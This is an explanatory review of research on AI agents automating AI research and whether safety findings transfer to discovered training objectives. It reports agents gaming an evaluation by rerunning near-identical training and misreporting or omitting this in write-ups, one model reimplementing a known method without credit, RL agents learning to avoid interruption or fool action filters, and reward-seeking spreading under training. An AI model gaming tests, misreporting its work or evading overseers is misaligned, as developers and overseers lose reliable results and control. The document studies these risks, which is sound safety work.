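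*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents early results from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. The test measures whether an agent can achieve an improvement similar to that of a training technique from a recent paper it has never seen. The first technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong baseline to beat, but no internet access. They could use any new method.

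Fable 5's method did not improve on the baseline. Sol's achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but slowed training considerably. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains outside the scope of the task, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from existing methods that Sol copied.

Both agents also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs, which raised the odds of getting a good score by chance. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own at all. A developer who trusted these write-ups could have replaced a familiar algorithm with one that was no better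 and had no safety record.

Epoch AI later ran the task with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original paper's result, so implementing a known idea was also difficult for them. InnovationEval has covered only one technique so far, and Owen and Bye plan to extend it.

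### AI4AI-Bench

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, August 2026) tests agents on ten research projects that each use a different kind of training algorithm. An agent had four hours on one GPU to improve a project's algorithm and could check its progress with a quick test. The researchers then ran the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours and measured the result with a final test that the agent could not run.

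A submission scores 0.1 if it only matches the project's original algorithm and 1 if it reaches the best possible result. One submission raised a model's accuracy at following instructions from 42.4 to 62.2 percent, which closed about a third of the gap to 100 percent, so it scored 0.41.

Chi and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and Kimi K3, most of them at several levels of reasoning effort. The average score over 290 attempts was 0.166, and Opus 5 did best, with 0.250. In 124 attempts, the agent did worse than the original algorithm or produced no usable model.

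These averages understate the agents' abilities because the top score is often unattainable. On one task, for example, a score of 1 would require a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve every problem in a programming benchmark. The raw results for four tasks give a better idea of what the agents could do.

| Task | Original algorithm | Worst usable submission | Best submission | Attempts that beat the original, of 29 |
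|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training with DPO: instructions followed | 42.4% | 40.0% | 62.2% | 22 |
| Reward model: better answer preferred | 74.9% | 38.3% | 77.1% | 8 |
| Unlearning: balanced score | 0.887 | 0.713 | 1.03 | 24 |
| Reinforcement learning on puzzles: puzzles solved | 17.0% | 0% | 100% | 17 |

The worst reward model scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so it usually rated the wrong answer higher. A chatbot trained with it would tend to learn the opposite of what the raters wanted. The final test detected this failure because it measured how often the reward model chose the right answer. The test for the DPO task measures only how well the model follows instructions, so it would not reveal weaker refusals.

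Not all of these gains came from new training algorithms. A language model sorted 263 submissions by what they changed. In 141, the agent adjusted only things like training length, learning rate or the choice of checkpoint. The other 122 changed how the model learned, and 87 of those changed the loss. The group of 122 averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest, though stronger agents were also more likely to attempt such changes. The share of submissions that changed how the model learned rose from 8 percent at the lowest reasoning effort to 64 percent at the highest.

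On the puzzle task, the agent submissions that earned perfect scores replaced GRPO with imitation of computed optimal moves. A safety result for GRPO would have little bearing on a model trained that way.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between engineering and invention. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers, neither of which was about training algorithms. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the two papers clearly rejected both results.

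OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that Sol scored 57.9 percent on an index of self-improvement, up from 41.7 percent for GPT-5.5. The index combines different kinds of work, such as debugging research code, speeding up computation and training another model, so a higher score does not show that Sol is better at designing objectives.

All of these results will soon be out of date. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models on July 9, 2026, when Fable 5 was already available. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The published results of InnovationEval and AI4AI-Bench do not include Fable 5.2.

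### Disclosure in system cards

Developers describe a model's risks and safety tests in a system card, which would be a natural place to disclose that an AI had helped design the training recipe. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page card for GPT-5.6 does not mention Sol's part in training Luna, even though OpenAI had advertised it. MiniMax was more open in the model card for M2.7, which describes the model's part in its own development.

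OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places all three models below the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement. That rating concerns what the models could do for future AI research, so a model could be far below the threshold even if an earlier AI had written the loss function used to train it.

No major developer seems to have publicly committed to repeating alignment tests specifically because the training objective has changed. Developers do retest new versions of their models. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI published a separate card for updated versions of Sol and Luna, with new evaluations of their capabilities and safeguards. A company that tests every version it releases will also test models trained with a new objective. But when a test result changes, outsiders can't tell whether the objective, the data or something else caused the change.

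### What outsiders cannot know

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes that the most consequential AI research happens inside companies that are "somewhat opaque to outside observers". The leading companies do not publish their full training recipes, so outsiders generally cannot find out which loss function a company used, whether a person or an AI proposed it, how many alternatives a search rejected, or whether safety was a factor in the selection.

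The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that companies are not using discovered objectives. OpenAI, for example, has the agents and computing power to search for them and strong commercial reasons to keep a successful one secret. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has also acknowledged that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors).

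Outsiders can't identify a model's training objective from its released weights, because many different objectives could have produced similar weights. Anyone can download M2.7 and test how it responds to harmful requests, but without knowing whether its developer used DPO or GRPO, they can't tell whether published findings about those algorithms apply to it.

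## What theory guarantees, and for which algorithms

A mathematical proof can establish a safety property without access to any company's models. Such proofs exist for a few update rules and loss functions that people designed. Each proof depends on particular features of the algorithm, so it may no longer apply if a search changes one line of code.

### Interruptions during learning

Suppose people sometimes stop a robot while it is learning, for instance when it is outdoors and rain would damage it. Each stop reduces the robot's reward, so it may learn to stay indoors or to disable the stop button. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked which update rules avoid this.

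They treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy. Write π for the policy the agent has learned and π_INT for the one that people impose. I(s) is a number from 0 to 1 that indicates whether situation s calls for an interruption, for example because the robot is near a cliff or an operator has sent a stop signal. The agent then picks action a with probability

θ · I(s) · π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π(a|s)

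where θ, also between 0 and 1, caps the chance of an interruption. The product θ · I(s) is the probability that the imposed policy takes over once someone has pressed the button. It does not describe how often people press it. An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy π still becomes as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions, even as θ approaches 1. People can still stop such an agent, but it does not learn to plan around them.

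The following example adapts one of their proofs. A robot in a workshop can stay there and earn 0.9, or do a job that earns 1 and leaves it in the yard. In the yard, it does another job, earns 1 and returns to the workshop. If a supervisor interrupts it in the yard, it returns to the workshop and earns nothing. Each step of delay halves a reward's value (γ = 0.5). Without interruptions, alternating between the two jobs is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and staying in the workshop forever is worth 1.8.

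Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard update rules, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in situation s. After a step that earns r and leads to s′, Q-learning moves the estimate towards

r + γ · (the highest Q(s′, a′) of any action a′)

Sarsa moves it towards

r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the robot actually takes next

If the supervisor interrupts half of all visits to the yard, Q-learning still values the yard by its best action, even on visits when the supervisor prevents that action. Sarsa values the yard by the average of what happened across all visits, interrupted or not. With enough training, the estimates settle at these values.

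| Action in the workshop | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the yard | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Stay | 1.9 | 1.8 |

In this example, the Q-learning robot keeps going out. Once the supervisor interrupts more than 30 percent of visits, the Sarsa robot switches to staying in the workshop, where nobody interrupts it.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a small modification makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The modified rule computes its target with an action drawn from the robot's own policy, whether or not the robot carried it out. In the example, this brings the estimates back to 2.0 and 1.9.

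The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every situation infinitely often. A button that always worked could keep the agent from ever trying some actions, so in the proof the button sometimes fails. In one schedule that meets the proof's conditions, θ is 1 − c/log t after t steps, for a constant c between 0 and 1. With c = 1, after a million steps about 7 percent of presses still do nothing, even where I(s) is 1. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows exploration. The theorem describes the limit of endless training, so it does not bound how strongly an agent avoids interruption after a finite number of steps.

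Orseau and Armstrong show that the result also holds in deterministic environments for an idealised agent that no computer could run. This is a counterexample to the view that any sufficiently intelligent reward-maximiser must resist being switched off, though the result depends on how the agent learns.

### Overridden actions

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) generalised the problem to any override of the agent's actions, including overrides that depend on the agent's policy. Examples include a safety filter, a damaged motor and an overseer who inspects a network before letting it act.

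An agent can evade overrides by steering towards situations where they are rarer, for example by hiding or by disabling an off switch. It can also change its policy so that it doesn't trigger them, for example by making its network look harmless to the overseer. In one experiment, an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a trained action filter.

Whether an agent has an incentive to do either depends on what its algorithm optimises.

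| Quantity optimised | Example | Incentive to avoid situations with overrides | Incentive to avoid triggering an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward received | Evolution strategies, genetic algorithms | Yes | Yes |
| Value assuming the best next action | Q-learning | No | No |
| Value assuming a next action from the agent's own policy | Modified Sarsa | No | No |
| Value given the next action actually taken | Sarsa | Yes | No, because the formula assumes that the current action goes ahead |

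Langlois and Everitt show that whether a rule is on-policy or off-policy does not predict how it responds to overrides, as other researchers had suspected it would. On-policy rules learn about the policy they follow, while off-policy rules can learn about a different one. Modified Sarsa is on-policy but ignores overrides just as Q-learning does. Predicting how a new rule will respond therefore requires examining its target.

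Ignoring overrides has a cost, too. An agent that acts as though its motors always work will not learn to avoid breaking them.

These results matter for automated search because Q-learning and Sarsa differ in only one term, which a language model could change by editing one line. In the workshop example, with half the visits interrupted, the Q-learning robot earns an average reward of 0.75 per step and the Sarsa robot earns 0.9. An outer loop that ranked update rules by reward would therefore pick Sarsa, the rule that teaches the robot to avoid its supervisor. More generally, an evolutionary outer loop has the objective in the first row of the table, so it favours any change to the inner loop that reduces the reward lost to interruptions. If nobody interrupts the robots during the search, the two rules earn the same reward, so the search would choose between them at random.

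The theorems also don't cover most of the algorithms that matter for language models. GRPO, for example, doesn't estimate future value, so it doesn't have the kind of target these proofs apply to.

### Choice models and the shape of a preference loss

For preference training, the guarantees concern fidelity to the raters. DPO's derivation assumes the KL-penalised goal and the Bradley–Terry model. It also assumes that log-loss is the right measure of how well the model predicts raters' choices. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability predicted for the choice a rater made.

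Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *DPO Unchained* that this combination belongs to a very large family. Developers can replace the Bradley–Terry model with other choice models, including ones that let raters decline to choose. Bradley–Terry forces a choice, even between answers that a rater finds impossible to compare. Developers can also replace the log-loss with another proper loss, meaning one that a forecaster minimizes on average by reporting the true probability. The KL penalty can change in a similar way. Any valid choice of loss and penalty works with any of the choice models.

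One consequence is that a preference loss need not be convex, or bowl-shaped. For example, the squared error is also a proper loss. Combining it with the Bradley–Terry model gives

f(x) = (1 − σ(x))², where x = βρ

This loss always falls as the margin grows, but it flattens at both ends. Its slope is −0.25 at x = 0 and only −0.013 at x = −5, where DPO's is −0.99. If training on other pairs had made a refusal much less likely, this loss would barely raise its probability again. The theory permits this loss because the loss measures the raters' choices faithfully, but that is little evidence of how well training will preserve a few refusals.

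Dropping monotonicity is harder to justify than dropping convexity. With a strictly proper loss, the penalty for a rater's choice falls as the predicted probability of that choice rises. If the choice model makes a choice more likely as its margin grows, the loss must therefore fall as the margin grows. DiscoPOP's loss rises with the margin near zero, so no strictly proper loss combined with such a choice model can produce it. This is an inference from DiscoPOP's formula, as are the comparisons below.

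To see what difference it makes, suppose that many raters compare the same two answers, and a share q prefers answer A. If training could set the margin of this pair freely, it would settle on the x that minimises

q · f(x) + (1 − q) · f(−x)

The table gives that value for three losses. IPO (identity preference optimization) is a human-designed method that uses the squared function (x − 1)².

| Share preferring A | DPO | IPO | DiscoPOP |
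|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | +0.48 or −0.48 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.80 | 2.29 |
| 100% | no limit | 1 | no limit |

DiscoPOP favors the answer that most raters prefer, provided that training does not get stuck in the local minimum. When raters are evenly split, DPO leaves the odds between the two answers as they were in the reference model, but DiscoPOP has two equally good solutions, one on each side of zero. At β = 0.05, these are margins of about ±9.6, which change the odds by a factor of about 15,000. If half the raters want the model to refuse a request and half want it to answer, the model could by chance end up strongly favoring either one.

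This calculation only approximates real training, because most datasets contain each pair once and changing one margin also changes others. But borderline requests are common in safety data, so the prediction is worth testing.

IPO's loss is not monotone either, since it rises once x exceeds 1. But x = 1 is the best value when raters are unanimous, so the loss rises only after the model has gone further than any level of agreement would justify. Its minimum is also at a positive margin (20 at β = 0.05), whereas DiscoPOP's local minimum is at a negative margin. A rule against all non-monotone losses would reject both, although only DiscoPOP starts by pushing the model the wrong way.

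### When every rater agrees

Pareto optimality is a weaker requirement than fidelity. It says that if every rater prefers answer A to answer B, the trained reward model should score A higher. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats written principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the raters. Earlier work showed that a reward model trained to the optimum can violate even this requirement.

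A minimal example shows why. Two features describe each answer, and a single rater's score is half the first feature plus the second.

| Answer | Features | Rater's score | Trained reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| c | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The reward model is also a weighted sum of features, with the length of its weight vector fixed at 1. Training on all three comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss gives weights of about (0.998, 0.055). The reward model then ranks b above c, although the only rater prefers c. Answer a differs a lot from the other two, so nearly all the available weight goes to the feature that distinguishes it. Answers b and c are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds little to the loss. With several raters, the length doesn't have to be fixed, because disagreements between them also keep the weights small.

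More flexible reward models do not solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that violations remain possible when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. The theorem covers every loss that is differentiable, strictly convex and bounded below, provided that its slope at zero has the correct sign. The DPO and IPO losses both qualify. A similar result holds for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width. Human-designed losses therefore lack a guarantee that many people would assume they have.

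Hollender and Kraiczy recover Pareto optimality in an idealised setting. The reward must be linear, the comparisons must cover all directions of difference evenly, and the two answers must be the same distance apart in every comparison. The loss must also satisfy certain assumptions.

A symmetry argument shows why evenly spread comparisons help and what condition the loss must meet. If the trained reward contradicts all the raters on some pair, reflecting its weight vector to correct that pair gives a vector of the same length that points closer to every rater's direction. Because the comparisons are evenly spread, the reward differences have the same sizes as before, but more of them agree with the raters. The total loss is therefore lower, as long as a correctly ranked pair always has a smaller loss than an incorrectly ranked pair with the same size of reward difference.

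Every loss that decreases as the margin grows meets this condition. IPO's squared loss also meets it, since (x − 1)² is smaller than (−x − 1)² for every positive x. DiscoPOP's loss fails it when x is small, since the loss is 0.875 for a correctly ranked pair at x = 0.05 but 0.808 at x = −0.05. The correctly ranked pair has the lower loss only once x exceeds about 0.21, which is a margin of 4.2 at β = 0.05. The argument therefore fails for DiscoPOP when differences are small, though that doesn't prove that a model trained with it would violate Pareto optimality.

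Even where Pareto optimality holds, it offers limited protection. It applies only when all the principles agree, and dangerous requests typically put helpfulness and harmlessness in conflict.

### Selection and unscored properties

Where no theorem applies, the effect of a search on refusals depends on how they correlate with the selection score. For a search like POISE's, which ranked 64 algorithms by mathematics scores, a simple model puts numbers on this. If scores and refusal rates jointly follow a normal distribution, the winner's expected refusal rate differs from the average candidate's by

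r · s · m

Here r is the correlation between score and refusal rate, s is the standard deviation of the refusal rates, and m is the expected highest value among 64 draws from a standard normal distribution, about 2.34. If s is 5 percentage points, the winner refuses 3.5 points more often than the average candidate when r = 0.3, and 3.5 points less often when r = −0.3.

The shift grows with the size of the search, reaching almost 5 points at r = −0.3 for the best of 1,000 algorithms. Noise reduces it. If half the variation in measured scores is luck, the 3.5-point shift becomes 2.5 points. Even with a correlation of zero, the winner has about a one in six chance of being more than 5 points below average.

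Nobody knows the correlation r in advance, and it could plausibly have either sign. A search will reject algorithms that make training collapse, as GCE-GRPO apparently did. A model that writes nonsense can't refuse reliably either, so this makes the correlation positive. The correlation can be negative when the score averages over many ordinary cases. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe two self-driving models trained to imitate people. One is better at predicting routine driving on wide roads, and the other is better in rare hazards. If hazards are rare enough, the first has the better average score even though it is far more dangerous.

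The same logic applies inside the inner loop, where reinforcement learning strengthens some of a model's traits and weakens others. A toy model in *Physics of RL* makes this concrete. Suppose a model reasons about how to please its grader in a fraction p of its attempts, and earns an average reward of u when it does and v when it doesn't. Its overall reward is

J = p · u + (1 − p) · v

If p = σ(z), where z is a quantity that training can adjust, the gradient of J with respect to z is p(1 − p)(u − v). The trait therefore spreads if it earns more reward than the alternative (u > v), but it spreads slowly while it is rare. For fixed u and v, the gradient at p = 0.5 is about 25 times the gradient at p = 0.01. In the meantime, the model may learn to do the task well without thinking about the grader, which closes the gap between u and v and stops the spread.

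Training on more varied environments can change which trait wins. If reasoning about the grader works in every environment, each environment reinforces it, while skills that work in only one environment have to develop separately. In the simulations in *Physics of RL*, a trait that starts out rarer can still win if training includes more environments. The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, such as sorting every attempt into one of two kinds.

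Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops this approach into a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it on several training pipelines. It also predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

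Evidence from full-scale training is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined four checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The researchers taught each checkpoint that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, and later checkpoints followed the grader more. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The models and their training differ too much for the second result to refute the first, but it shows that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking.

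A discovered algorithm could change every quantity in the toy model, including how fast each skill improves and how much learning in one environment affects behaviour in another. A search that scores algorithms only on reward would favour any such change that raised reward, regardless of which traits it spread.

### The argument for carry-over

Despite all this, there is a reasonable argument for assuming that safety results carry over to discovered algorithms:

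1. Discovered algorithms recombine parts that people already understand.
2. A model's behaviour comes mainly from its data and starting point.
3. Therefore, a safety result obtained with a human-designed algorithm also holds for a discovered one.

The searches mostly support the first premise. Sygkounas and colleagues judged that their winning rules recombined known mechanisms, and DiscoPOP mixes two familiar losses. DiscoRL is the main exception, because its rule is a trained network. But a combination can lack a property that all its parts have. Both of DiscoPOP's losses fall as the margin grows, but their mixture rises where the margin is near zero, because its weights depend on the margin.

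Restricting the search can guarantee properties that a formula can express. If candidates can only mix decreasing losses with constant weights, every candidate will be a decreasing loss, and no one has to check them individually. Alfano and colleagues' monotone networks worked on a similar principle. But no one has found a property of the formula that guarantees that a model will keep refusing dangerous requests.

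There is also evidence for the second premise. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They traced two unwanted behaviours of a version of Gemini, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the model that wrote the examples. For small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with another model's removed the behaviours. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates how reinforcement learning can amplify a model's existing tendencies, which would make earlier training matter even more.

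However, the loss affects what a model learns from its data. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They wanted a missed case to count 99 times as much as a false alarm. Building that weight into the loss worked worse than training with an ordinary loss and adjusting the predictions afterwards, even when measured by the weighted loss. This held in every run and at every stage of training.

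Autor and colleagues explain that the weighted loss inflates predictions and so weakens the incentive to learn to tell cases apart. With a weight of 99, the best prediction is 0.92 for a patient with a 10 percent chance of pneumonia and 0.99 for a patient with a 50 percent chance, so learning to distinguish the two patients reduces the loss only a little. A loss that penalised harmful answers very heavily could have a similar side effect, although classifying X-rays is very different from refusing requests.

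In reinforcement learning, the premise is also hard to state clearly. The model trains on its own answers, so changing the update rule also changes the data. Even when the data is the cause, inspecting it may not help. Engels and Nanda found that replacing the answers removed behaviours that dropping the suspicious prompts entirely did not.

The best reply is that a moderate effect of the loss is compatible with the word "mainly" in the premise. In preference training on a fixed dataset, the data could still explain most of the differences between models.

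But if the premise is only that strong, the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the choice of algorithm explains 10 percent of the variance in refusal rates, and the overall standard deviation is 5 points. The standard deviation due to the algorithm is then about 1.6 points. If refusal rates and selection scores correlate at −0.5 across algorithms, a model trained with the top-scoring algorithm of 64 will refuse about 1.9 points less often than one trained with the average candidate. A chatbot that complied with 2 percent of harmful requests would then comply with nearly 4 percent.

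Defenders of carry-over could instead claim only that the old result is a sensible first guess and that the developer should test the new model anyway. Theory supports this position best, because Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's guarantee does not depend on the training algorithm. Each discovered algorithm therefore doesn't require a new theorem. Their simplest method needs 3,506 newly sampled requirements and about 70,000 test examples to estimate, to within 0.1 and with 95 percent confidence, how much worse a model does on the full range of requirements than on those used in training. That margin is lenient because the error is in squared units. A model that missed every new requirement by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 would have an error of only 0.09. A more precise estimate requires many more examples.

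## Experiments that change the objective and measure safety

To test whether a model's behaviour comes mainly from its data and starting point, researchers can train copies of one model on the same data with different objectives, then count the harmful answers from each copy. Apparently nobody has published such an experiment with a discovered loss or update rule. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), which presents a discovered algorithm for learning from demonstrations, notes that automated discovery "obscures its properties and behavior" and calls analysis of such algorithms essential.

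*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B once, then trained that checkpoint with each of four human-designed methods on the same mixture of instructions and safety examples. Adding a discovered loss such as DiscoPOP to this comparison would take only one more training run. For now, the evidence comes from objectives that people designed, and some of it generalizes beyond those objectives better than the rest.

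### How training on refusals can reduce refusals

DPO can widen the margin between two answers while making both less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement and find that the lost probability can go to answers with the opposite meaning.

The simplest experiment used DPO to train a model on one prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with single-word answers. With No as the chosen answer and Never as the rejected one, the small model OLMo-1B's probability of answering No fell from 0.85 to 0.01 (averaged over ten prompts), and Yes became much more likely. With Yes chosen and No rejected, the probability of Yes also fell, but it shifted to harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes".

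The way a model picks its next word explains this. The model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and stores another list of the same length for each word. To score a word, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A higher score means a higher probability. To widen the margin, training moves h in the direction of the chosen word's list minus the rejected word's list.

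In the invented example below, each list has two numbers. The first is high for negative words, and the second is high for mild ones. The direction is (3, 1) − (4, 0) = (−1, 1).

| Word | List | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (3, 1) | −2 |
| Never (rejected) | (4, 0) | −4 |
| Yes | (−3, 1) | +4 |

The margin between No and Never grows by 2, as intended. But No is less negative than Never, so training moves the model away from negative words in general, and Yes gains the most. Real training also changes the words' own lists, which works against the effect. Even so, the chosen word's probability dropped by at least 0.21 in all these experiments.

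The result reaches well beyond DPO. For any loss of the form f(βρ), the gradient for one pair is

f′(βρ) · β · ∇ρ

and the choice of f affects only the first factor, which is a single number. If training on one pair takes small steps, every loss that falls as the margin grows therefore moves the model along the same path. The losses differ only in how fast they move it and where they stop. Razin and colleagues prove their results for convex losses that fall near the starting margin, and they saw similar displacement with IPO.

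DiscoPOP's loss meets neither condition. Its first step would go in the opposite direction, making Yes less likely in the example, but a pair that got past the hump would then follow DPO's path. With many pairs, f also determines how much each pair counts, so a discovered loss could reduce or increase displacement on a real dataset.

Razin and colleagues then used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to each request they took from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. They preferred refusals to answers that complied, and used a reward model to choose when both answers refused or both complied. Training on these pairs cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. These rates are for the training requests, but the drops on unseen requests were similar. Refusal was the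 only goal of the training, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the result.

The models already refused most of the requests, so both answers were refusals in more than 70 percent of the pairs. Training on such a pair teaches the model to prefer one refusal to another, such as "No" to "Never", and the lost probability can go to an answer that complies.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. Let H₊ be the sum of the lists h at every position in the chosen answer, and H₋ the same sum for the rejected answer. The score is

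H₊ · H₋ − |H₊|²

and it is high when the two answers look alike to the model. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs from a public dataset. Groups with higher scores always had larger falls in the probability of the chosen answers. A simple count of the edits that separate the two texts did not predict this.

Two remedies prevented the loss of refusals. The first kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest scores, after a correction for length, and the second kept all the data but added a loss term that rewards imitation of the chosen answer. Filtering raised refusal rates more, but the imitation term is the better test of whether safety results carry over from one objective to another, because it left the model and the data unchanged. Without that term, Llama lost more than half of its refusals, so a developer who had tested the version with it would have been badly wrong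 to assume that the result held for plain DPO.

A wide margin can also leave behaviour unchanged. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three failed attempts to use DPO to stop a small Brazilian-Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. In one of them, accuracy on the training pairs was almost perfect, yet the model's own answers stayed the same. The margin compares two finished texts, but a model writing its own answer has to produce a first word, and this model still started by complying. A search that selected losses by their accuracy on safety pairs could therefore pick one that had no effect on refusals.

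### Eleven losses on one safety dataset

Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, used eleven human-designed losses to train the chat version of Falcon 11B on 47,077 comparisons between a safer and a less safe answer. A classifier then judged each model's answers to harmful requests, some plain and some with tricks designed to get past refusals. The table leaves out three losses with plain-request scores between 99.81 and 99.83 percent.

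| Loss | Safe answers to plain requests, % | Successful attacks, % | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 64.42 | 45.60 | 0.387 |
| ORPO | 66.35 | 33.06 | – |
| SPPO | 95.13 | 8.22 | 0.380 |
| NCA | 97.97 | 3.47 | 0.371 |
| KTO | 98.67 | 1.11 | 0.363 |
| DPO | 99.30 | 1.04 | 0.373 |
| SLiC (hinge function) | 99.84 | 0.44 | 0.360 |
| Robust DPO | 99.86 | 0.06 | 0.387 |
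| IPO | 99.87 | 0.07 | 0.274 |

Safety depended on the objective. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which combines imitation of the chosen answer with a term that compares it with the rejected one, barely improved on the starting model, while most of the other losses nearly eliminated harmful answers.

The last four losses in the table depend only on the margin, as DiscoPOP does, and all scored above 99 percent. This is some reason to expect DiscoPOP to score similarly, provided its local minimum doesn't trap too many pairs. But even among these four, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the model trained with DPO as against the one trained with robust DPO.

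Alami and colleagues report one result per loss, without error bars, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Their safety tests also do not penalise a model that refuses everything. IPO had the best safety score on plain requests, but its model's instruction-following score fell by more than a quarter. Excessive refusal or general damage from training too far could explain the drop.

Comparing two losses only on a benchmark of harmful requests can miss most of the difference in safety between them. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) introduces B-DPO, a variant of DPO. On one such benchmark, B-DPO beat an earlier variant, SafeDPO, by 5.5 points (92.0 percent against 86.5). Against an attack that adds a computer-generated string to the request, the gap was 35 points (81.8 percent against 46.7).

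### Six objectives on harmless data

Developers often fine-tune a safe model on harmless material, such as mathematics problems, and this can weaken its refusals. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six objectives for this kind of training. Three of them were supervised fine-tuning, DPO and ORPO. The other three modify supervised fine-tuning:

- KL-regularised fine-tuning adds a penalty for drifting from the starting model.
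- Conditional fine-tuning puts a marker in front of each prompt, for example to label it as safe or unsafe.
- Inoculation prompting adds a request for bad behaviour to half of the training prompts, so that the model links such behaviour to the request.

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the same learning rate for every objective and budgets from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. After training, the researchers tried five standard methods for getting past refusals. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the budgets, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

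| Objective | Mathematics | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.5 ± 1.2 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 12.3 ± 1.9 | 12.4 ± 1.7 |
| KL-regularised | 11.5 ± 1.6 | 11.0 ± 1.7 | 12.0 ± 1.8 | 11.7 ± 1.7 |
| DPO | 9.1 ± 1.3 | 10.9 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.6 ± 1.7 |
| ORPO | 6.8 ± 1.0 | 11.5 ± 1.7 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 11.5 ± 1.7 |
| Conditional | 9.5 ± 1.4 | 10.8 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.8 |
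| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 ± 1.4 | 12.4 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 |

On three of the four datasets, the averages are too close to tell the six objectives apart. On law, for example, they are all within half a point of each other. On mathematics, ORPO was the safest and the KL penalty the least safe, although the abstract of *Objective Matters* lists both among the objectives that limit the damage.

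Averaging over training budgets may hide differences that appear late in training. Vennemeyer and colleagues report that the objectives were about equally safe up to 50,000 tokens and diverged at 200,000 to 400,000, where supervised fine-tuning and DPO became the most vulnerable. When they compared five models, the results clustered by model at 25,000 tokens and began to cluster by objective at 400,000, so the starting model dominated early and the objective gained influence later. In a search that saves compute by giving most candidates only a short run, two objectives could therefore look equally safe but differ after full training.

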